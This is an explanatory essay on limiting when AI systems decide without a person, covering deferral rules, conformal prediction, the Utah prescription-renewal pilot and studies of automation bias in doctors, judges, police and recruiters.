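A deployer can restrict what a system does without a person, rather than running it freely or switching it off. Some restrictions depend on the case. For example, software may report a clearly normal chest X-ray by itself but must pass a doubtful one to a radiologist. Other restrictions depend on the action, so software may renew a prescription but never change the dose, however high its confidence. Limits on cases work only if the system's stated uncertainty is a good guide to its errors, but limits on actions cap the harm from a confident mistake even when it is not.

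### Chow's rule

The standard rule for deferral comes from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a correct decision has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and passing the case to a person has a loss of *d*. Let *p* be the model's probability for its most likely answer.

1. If the system decides alone, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is 1 − *p*.
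2. If it defers, the cost is *d*.
3. Deferring is therefore cheaper when 1 − *p* > *d*, which is the same as *p* < 1 − *d*.

The cost *d* has to cover both the person's time and the mistakes the person will make. If a hospital considers a deferral one-twentieth as bad as a wrong reading, *d* is 0.05, and the system should decide alone only when its top probability is at least 95%. Here is an invented example with 1,000 cases:

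| Top probability | Cases | Cost if the system decides | Cost if it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 7 | 35 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| 70% | 100 | 30 | 5 |

The total loss is 57 if the system decides everything, 50 if everything is sent to a person, and 7 + 10 + 5 = 22 under Chow's rule.

The rule compares a probability with a cost, so it needs calibrated scores. If the model were right in only 80% of the 700 cases it scored at 99%, those cases would produce 140 errors. The rule would still let the system decide them, even though deferring them would cost the equivalent of only 35 errors. A tester should therefore check calibration most carefully among the highest scores, because nobody else will review those cases.

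When one kind of error is worse than the other, the rule produces two cut-offs. Suppose the hospital that considers a missed cancer 19 times as bad as a needless recall considers a radiologist's review 0.4 times as bad as one. For a woman with risk *p* of cancer, the expected harm, measured in needless recalls, is 19*p* if the software clears her, 1 − *p* if it recalls her, and 0.4 if it defers to a radiologist. The software should therefore clear women whose risk is below about 2%, recall those whose risk is above 60%, and leave the rest to a radiologist.

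Chow's rule does not protect against unfamiliar cases. A model can report 99% confidence on an image from an unfamiliar scanner, and its calibration on familiar images is no evidence that this figure is accurate. The deployer also needs entry conditions that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as the patient's age, the make of the scanner and a minimum image quality.

### Learning to defer

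Chow's rule penalises every deferral equally, although people are better at some cases than at others. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) addressed this in *Predict Responsibly* with *learning to defer*, which trains the model together with a second function that chooses whether the model or a person handles each case. The training minimises the total of the model's errors on the cases it handles and the person's errors on the rest.

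Ignoring the demands on the person's time, the best policy is to defer whenever the person is more likely than the model to be right (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*). Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 80% on each of two scans. Radiologists are right about 95% of scans like the first, but only 65% of scans like the second. The system should defer the first and decide the second itself. Chow's rule would treat them alike because it depends only on the model's confidence. Some hospitals may find this policy hard to accept, because it leaves the software to decide some of the hardest cases alone.

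In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) tested a method of this kind on archived British mammograms. Compared with the usual double reading, it produced 25% fewer false positives with the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. The clinicians had read those mammograms as part of their normal mix of cases. If they received only the cases the software deferred to them, their error rates might change, and the system would then be using outdated error rates to decide when to defer.

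The method also needs past cases for which the deployer knows both the person's decision and the right answer. A hospital can often assemble such cases, but a parole board cannot for prisoners it refused to release. The board therefore has no direct way to learn where its members are more reliable than a model.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* offers a guarantee even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005). The method produces a set of possible answers which contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. In its simplest form it has four steps:

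1. Take some cases with known answers that played no part in training, say 199.
2. For each case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A large result means that the model gave the right answer a low probability.
3. Sort the 199 results and take the 190th smallest. Suppose it is 0.88.
4. For a new case, keep every answer whose result would be 0.88 or less, which means every answer with a probability of at least 12%.

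If the model gives "normal" 97% and "abnormal" 3%, only "normal" remains as a possible answer, and the system may decide alone. If the split is 70% to 30%, both answers remain and the case goes to a person.

The guarantee holds because the new case's result, when ranked with the other 199, is equally likely to fall in any of the 200 positions. It therefore has at least a 95% chance (190 / 200) of being no larger than the cut-off. In general, with *n* cases and an accepted error rate of *α*, the cut-off is the result in position (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up.

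This argument assumes that the old and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Cases from a new hospital, or from the same hospital after its patients have changed, break this assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average over all cases, not to the cases the system decides alone. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sets contain both answers. Those sets cannot be wrong, so if the overall error rate is 5%, all 50 errors fall among the other 600 cases, where the error rate is 8.3%. The problem is worse for rare diseases. If 5% of patients are ill, a system that labels everyone "normal" satisfies a 95% guarantee. Developers can fix this by doing the calculation separately for ill patients, so that "abnormal" appears in the set for at least 95% of them. Buyers should therefore ask which patients a 95%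 guarantee covers.

### Software that reports without a doctor

In 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, an autonomous system that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested it on 900 patients at primary care clinics in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, and found a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 patients had the disease, the system would miss about 13 of them and refer about 84 others needlessly.

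The limits on the system make those error rates easier to accept. It was restricted to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of this eye disease, and it gives no result if the photographs are too poor. It can refer a patient to an eye specialist or advise another test in a year, but it cannot start a treatment. The disease usually develops slowly, so the next test gives many of the missed patients another chance to be diagnosed.

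When software signs off chest X-rays as normal, a patient whose X-ray it wrongly clears may have no further test. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested such a product on the X-rays of 1,529 Danish hospital patients. Specialists judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, and the software recognised 1,090 of these, a sensitivity of 99.1%. To reach that sensitivity, it could clear only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays.

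The software would therefore have reported 130 X-rays alone, 8.5% of the total, and 10 of them (one in 13) were abnormal, an error rate that the 99.1% figure does not show. Most of the ten had minor findings, and the software cleared one of the 617 X-rays with critical abnormalities. The radiologists' original reports had missed 28% of the abnormal X-rays and 6.5% of the critical ones. This is good evidence for letting the software clear images in hospitals like these, though doing so would save little work there. A clinic where most X-rays are normal would save more, but would have to measure the error rate among its own cleared patients.

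### Levels of autonomy and permitted actions

Engineers often describe limits on a system's actions with a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978. At level 1 a person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action. At level 7 the computer acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only if asked, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

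A single level of automation can obscure differences between the stages of a decision, so *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) applies the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a doctor may approve every prescription while software conducts the whole interview with the patient. The final choice is then at level 5, but information gathering is much more autonomous, and the doctor may never learn of a symptom that the software failed to ask about.

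A deployer can make a level of autonomy testable by listing the permitted actions and blocking everything else. A list of forbidden actions is weaker, because whoever writes it has to foresee every way of doing harm. The block should also sit outside the model. A prescribing system instructed not to change doses may still change one when it receives a strange input, but it cannot do so if the pharmacy connection accepts only the drug and dose on the existing prescription. Before launch, a tester can attempt each forbidden action and confirm that the connection rejects it.

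*Stop conditions* specify when the system must give up a case or stop working altogether. It might have to give up a case when a patient reports bleeding, and stop altogether after a serious injury. Stop conditions should also limit quantities, such as the number of renewals a patient may have before seeing a clinician, because a long series of individually harmless actions can add up to harm.

### The Utah prescription pilot

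Utah's pilot uses most of these limits. In October 2025 the state agreed to set aside particular rules for Doctronic, a telehealth company, for a limited time. The service started in January 2026. The software does not diagnose, and may only renew, for 30, 60 or 90 days, a prescription that a clinician has already written. The list of permitted drugs in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) had 192 entries, including vitamins, antidepressants and blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

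A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label or bottle.
2. The software checks a national pharmacy database, Surescripts. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it recommends or issues the renewal. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the case to a physician.

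Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point. The agreement reduces the physicians' role in three phases, which correspond roughly to levels on Sheridan and Verplank's scale:

| Phase | Cases | What physicians review | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | 5 |
| **2** | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone | 7 |
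| **3** | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month | About 8 |

The signed agreement sets the first figure at 250 patients in total, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary from March, gives the same figure. The state later changed the rule, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and only if the office approves. Some press reports give this later version, 250 for each class of drug.

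The change makes the test much stricter. If blood thinners made up 2% of requests, the first 250 cases would have included about five of them. By the rule of three, 250 blood-thinner renewals without an error would put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the error rate for that group, provided the reviewing physicians notice the errors.

The change left a weakness in the agreement, which names the measures the state will examine, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no figure that Doctronic has to reach. Under Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, for psychiatric medicines, the rate at which physicians agree with the software must exceed 98% for the first 250 requests and 99% for the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

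### What the pilot found

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious. Out of every 100 requests, that makes:

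| | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **Software recommended renewal** | 66 | 6 |
| **Software passed the case on** | 19 | 9 |

A second physician reviewed the recommendations that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that agreement rises from 91% to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician approved it. This method can only raise the figure, because the second physician did not review the renewals that the first had approved. Physicians also disagree with each other, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, describes reviewers as agreeing with the software as often as with one another. But even 97% would fall short of the standard that the state set for Legion.

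The reviewers worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. They also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so their agreement is poor evidence of whether it missed relevant symptoms. A stronger test would compare the software's decisions with those of a physician who independently interviewed a random sample of the same patients. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

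After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in the cases of disagreement as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the state judged harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

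### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They objected that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, in which someone has to check for side effects and new drug interactions and consider whether the medicine still works. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, later gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), a professional body for internists, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by physicians.

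The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The first point is a good answer about phase 1, but phase 1 is meant to justify later phases in which no physician approves the renewal first. A physician could still telephone the patient or cancel further supplies in phase 2, but most patients would have no such check in phase 3.

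Two weeks later the state accepted part of the criticism. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and adding stop conditions for other medicines. For example, before renewing the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, the software would ask about unusual bruising, signs of bleeding in the brain, recent use of painkillers such as ibuprofen, and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year, with current laboratory results on file.

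The memorandum is less convincing on medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not kidney function or blood pressure. The office acknowledged that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. It still chose only to encourage patients to share their records, arguing in part that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But in the same memorandum it proposed laboratory checks for several drugs on the list. Its better argument is that many ordinary renewals also happen without full records, so a strict requirement would hold the software to a higher standard than some clinics and shut out patients who have no regular doctor.

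Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in phase 1. The state has removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache medicines, from the list. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the state had to make a new decision for it to continue. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three further approvals in the wider programme in October. In one of the newer pilots, Nolla Health's software may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. Two physicians must approve every prescription at first, and a severe injury in any such pilot would return all its cases to human review.

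Utah is also preparing a permanent law. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a draft of 24 November divides clinical AI into three classes. An *assistive* system takes no clinical action until a clinician decides. A *directive* system acts under an approved protocol, and a clinician reviews the action afterwards. An *integrated autonomous* system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review, which the draft defines as a clinician's evaluation of "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. By that definition, checking a 5% sample would not count as meaningful review of the other 95%.

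### Authority in one direction

Utah's software may approve a renewal but can't make the final decision to refuse one, because a physician sees every case in which it finds a problem. Deployers in other fields can likewise let a system grant something alone but leave refusals to people. A parole tool might move a prisoner's hearing earlier, and a hiring tool might invite an applicant to an interview, but neither could reject anyone on its own.

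Under Louisiana's 2024 law, a moderate or high TIGER score prevents a prisoner from having a parole hearing, but a low score does not release anyone. The system can therefore act alone only against the prisoner, and it does so in the cases where its errors are hardest to detect. If the legislature had wanted to save the parole board's time, it could have used low scores to shorten some hearings and kept full hearings for everyone else.

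After a wrongful arrest, Detroit adopted a limit that protects suspects. In January 2020 the city's police arrested Robert Williams at his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurred image from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor, who had seen only the video, then picked Williams out of a set of photographs. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody for a crime he had not committed.

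In June 2024 the city settled his lawsuit and agreed that its police may not arrest anyone based only on a facial recognition match. They also may not put someone in a photographic line-up because of a match unless they have independent evidence linking that person to the crime. This second restriction matters because the software searches a large collection for the face most like the culprit's, so a witness who then picks out that face may only be confirming the resemblance. To address the same risk, EU law generally requires two people to verify such a match before anyone acts on it.

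An auditor can check Detroit's rule by reading each arrest file for evidence that does not come from the match. But the word "alone" needs a definition. If living in the same city counts as further evidence, nearly any match will pass.

Employers often use software to automatically reject applicants who lack a simple requirement, such as a licence or a work permit. This does little harm if the requirement is real and the form records it correctly. But the same mechanism can also enforce a rule that an employer could not openly defend. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission alleged that iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. More than 200 qualified applicants were rejected. One discovered the rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company denied wrongdoing and settled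 for $365,000 in 2023.

Letting software decide in only one direction works less well in hiring than in medicine because interview places are limited. If software may invite applicants but not reject them, and it fills all 50 places from a pool of 1,000, it has in effect rejected 950 people. The employer can reduce this effect by reserving some places for applicants whom recruiters choose without seeing the software's scores.

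A favourable decision can harm people other than the person assessed. For example, a parole system may release someone who then commits a violent crime. Limiting a system to favourable decisions protects the person it assesses, but the deployer still has to measure how its approvals affect others.

### Should people keep some decisions whatever the error rate?

All these limits could in principle loosen as a system improves, but some critics argue that certain decisions should stay with people however good the system becomes. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can, and included a judge's work among his examples. On this view, a person facing the loss of their liberty is owed the attention of someone who can understand their reasons and take responsibility for rejecting them, which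 a system cannot provide just by making fewer errors.

In *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) ask whether the people subject to a system could reasonably endorse its use. The answer depends on the system's reliability, the stakes, how burdens are distributed, and whether the system holds people to account for things within their control. Even a highly accurate TIGER score could fail on the last point, because it uses age at first arrest, which a prisoner cannot change, and leaves out rehabilitation in prison.

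One objection to reserving decisions about liberty for humans is that human errors also deprive people of their liberty. If a board decides 12% of 10,000 cases wrongly and a system would decide 8% wrongly, keeping the decision with the board means 400 more errors, and the people who suffer them might reasonably prefer the system. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that an algorithm could have cut the number of defendants whom New York judges jailed before trial by up to 42% without more missed court dates. This figure came from a simulation that relied on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Still, even half that reduction would be a large benefit to give up for the sake of having a human decide.

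This reply is strongest in diagnosis. A patient with a chest X-ray mainly wants to know whether something is wrong, and later tests can often show whether the diagnosis was right. If software misses fewer tumours than radiologists do, insisting on a radiologist's judgment for its own sake would harm patients. Delay can also harm them. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed, although it does not show how many of those deaths easier renewals would prevent.

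The reply is weaker for parole, because the parties may disagree about what counts as an error. Rearrest is only a proxy for reoffending, and a board also has to decide how much risk the public should bear and how much a prisoner's conduct since the crime should matter. An algorithm can apply answers to those questions, but its accuracy is no evidence that the answers are right.

The objection would also apply without a computer. If Louisiana's officials had worked out the same score by hand and refused Calvin Alexander a hearing because of it, he would have had the same complaint: he had no chance to put his case to someone with the power to depart from the score. The argument from principle therefore supports a right to be heard before a final refusal of liberty, but it does not require a person to make every decision in the process. A state could let software approve the clear releases,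 if the evidence on public safety were good enough, and still guarantee everyone else a hearing. It would have to pay for the hearings and accept that boards will sometimes be wrong when the score was right.

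## Whether human reviewers catch the system's errors

Most rules on high-stakes AI, from the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, rely on a person to check the system's output. The check reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects wrong outputs more often than they overturn right ones. A deployer can measure this before launch, though few do. In many experiments, a person and a system together did worse than the system alone.

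### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of those errors but overturns 3% of the correct decisions.

1. The system makes 500 errors. The reviewer corrects 200 of them, which leaves 300.
2. The other 9,500 outputs are correct. The reviewer overturns 285 of them.
3. The final number of errors is 300 + 285 = 585, or 5.85%, which is worse than having no review.

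In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *w* the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly overturns, the final error rate is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *w*

Review lowers the error rate only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *w*. The more accurate the system, the harder this is to achieve, as the same reviewer's results with three different systems show:

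| System's error rate | Error rate after review | Most correct outputs the reviewer can overturn without doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.85% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 3.57% | 0.4% |

Counting all errors equally can be misleading. The reviewer in the first example corrects 200 errors and adds 285, but the review is still worthwhile if the corrected errors are on average more than 1.4 times as bad as the added ones. A radiologist who catches missed cancers but also causes some needless recalls easily meets that condition. A tester should therefore count each kind of error separately.

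The share of outputs that a reviewer changes is a poor measure of the quality of the review. The reviewer in the example changes 485 of 10,000 outputs. Another reviewer could also change 485, all of them errors, and leave only 15 errors uncorrected.

### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions for effective oversight. The person must be able to change the outcome, know enough about the situation, be in control of their own actions and attention, and want to reduce the risk. A deployer can turn these into more practical requirements and check each of them before launch:

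| The reviewer needs | What goes wrong without it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent information** | The reviewer sees only what the model saw, so errors in the data go unnoticed | List the facts the reviewer can get that the model does not have |
| **Time** | The reviewer approves cases unread | Time staff on complete cases and multiply by the expected caseload |
| **Competence** | The reviewer cannot tell a wrong output from a surprising one | Test reviewers on cases with known answers, without the system |
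| **Authority** | The reviewer sees the error but lets it stand | Find out who must justify a departure from the output, and to whom |
| **Feedback** | The reviewer never learns when to trust the system | Trace how outcomes get back to the person who made the decision |

The time needed for review is easy to underestimate. Reviewing 200 prescription renewals at two minutes each takes six hours and 40 minutes, most of a physician's working day. Reviewers may also lack authority in practice, even when the rules grant it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises data protection in the EU's institutions, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that staff may not override a system because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. If employees must give a written reason only when they disagree with the system, agreeing is safer for them.

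Even willing reviewers can miss errors, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for objects in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The share of errors a reviewer catches may therefore fall as the system improves and errors become rarer.

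### Automation bias among doctors

*Automation bias* is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured it in 27 radiologists, who sorted 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

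| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have read correctly without one. Still, the gap is too large to blame on a few difficult images. Experience protected readers more in a smaller experiment with brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. When software falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of ratings that were "unremarkable" fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63% among very experienced ones.

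Doctors trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% used them, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the average loss on those cases was about 28 points.

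Doctors can also give good advice too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which software read chest X-rays better than 78% of them did, by one measure, yet access to it did not improve their average accuracy. The researchers called this *automation neglect*. Simply making reviewers more sceptical could therefore increase their errors.

### Doctors with language models

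In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. After answering each question, the doctors saw an answer from a language model that searches medical texts and cites its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the model's answer, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, as they corrected 110 of their mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

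The published counts also show how the software would have done without the doctors:

| | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Software wrong | 92 of 736 (12.5%) |
| Doctor's final answer right when the software was wrong | 31 of 92 (34%) |
| Doctor's final answer wrong when the software was right | 67 of 644 (10%) |
| Final errors | 61 + 67 = 128 of 736 (17.4%) |

The doctors thus did better with the software than without it, but their review did not make the answers more accurate than the software's alone. When the software is wrong 12.5% of the time, a reviewer who catches 34% of the errors improves accuracy only if they reject fewer than 5% of the right answers, and these doctors rejected 10%. The result applies to exam-style questions, where all the relevant facts are in the text. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question or examine the skin, and those are the best sources of independent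 information.

The sources that the software cited made doctors more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. When doctors were right at first and the software was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no source supported the software, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been harder to reject for other reasons. Still, a citation looks like independent evidence to a reviewer, even though the system under review chose it.

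*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial that found no clear benefit from giving doctors access to GPT-4. Doctors with access scored 76% on diagnostic cases and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging results for human review. General cardiologists usually identified clinically significant invented details when they worked with the model, and the combination led to fewer errors overall. They reported such details in 6.5% of the model's responses, but the true rate may be higher because they could report only what they noticed.

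### Human–AI teams across many tasks

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. The combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

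The result depended on which of them was better. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
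| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review works best on tasks where the system is weakest. As models improve, more tasks will resemble the hotel-review task, and deployers will need new evidence that the reviewer still helps. The experiments covered many tasks, some of them far from medicine or law, and the participants often had no special training, so the average should not be applied to a particular hospital or court.

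### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become less able to catch errors if they stop practising the task. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to detect adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without the software before and after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

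The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than the software may have caused the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

A Norwegian trial that followed the same doctors before, during and after their use of such software found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, analysed 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

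| | Before | With software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' results were about the same before and after. Given the statistical uncertainty, the experienced doctors' results could have fallen by up to about 5 points, slightly less than the 6-point fall in Poland. The two studies are hard to compare because they counted different growths. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

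Loss of skill is a risk worth monitoring, though this evidence does not establish that it occurs. A hospital can monitor it by having doctors work without the software on a random sample of days and comparing their detection rates over time. The hospital will also need doctors who can work without the software if it ever suspends the system.

### Judges and risk scores

In the United States, judges often depart from risk scores. The best test of whether scores help them comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and eight facts about criminal history to predict missed court dates and new crimes, and a formula turns its scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim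 data on about 1,900 cases.

Judges' decisions hide some of the outcomes needed to assess them, but randomisation partly solves this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants:

| | Released without cash bail | Of these, offended | Of these, did not offend |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the score** | 750 | 150 | 600 |
| **With the score** | 720 | 135 | 585 |

With the score, the judge makes 15 fewer mistaken releases. The groups were formed at random, so both should contain about the same number of people who would not offend if released. The score group has 15 fewer such people among those released, so the judge must have wrongly imposed bail on 15 more. The total number of errors is therefore the same in both groups, though nobody knows what it is.

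In an experiment on bail decisions, the judge departed from the algorithm's recommendation in 30% of cases when it was not shown and in 25% when it was. Seeing the recommendation did not change the judge's overall error rate. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same experiment, also found little overall effect on decisions. Following the recommendation automatically would have been worse than leaving the judge to decide, mainly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended.

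That does not prove that the scores ranked defendants badly, since a more lenient formula using the same scores might have done better. When judges did not see the recommendation, the formula called for cash bail in 37% of cases and judges imposed it in 25%.

Other studies suggest that judges' overrides are often poor. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same score. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviewed research on pretrial and sentencing decisions and concluded that risk scores had so far had "at most modest effects" on these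 decisions, partly because judges often override the scores.

### Police and recruiters

Spanish police rarely change the risk ratings produced by their software, VioGén. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire and the software rates her risk of further violence. That rating determines the protection she gets. Officers can raise it but not lower it. According to the Eticas Foundation's *External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), they leave it unchanged in about 95% of cases.

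The rating can be badly wrong. In 2024 the New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 women who were killed after an assessment. The software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Most women receive one of those ratings, so some killings would occur among them even if the tool worked well. The 95% figure also doesn't prove that officers approve ratings without thinking. To find out, Spain would have to compare later violence in cases where officers changed the rating with later violence in similar cases where they didn't, and account for the effect of any extra protection that followed.

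*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct biased hiring recommendations. Its 528 participants chose between applicants for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, they selected applicants of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Employers therefore cannot assume that recruiters who choose fairly on their own will correct for biased software.

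The participants were not deciding on real jobs, but professionals would face the same difficulty. If two applicants are equally qualified, recommending either of them looks reasonable. A recruiter who reviews one case at a time never sees the bias. It appears only in the pattern across many decisions, so someone also has to check the totals.

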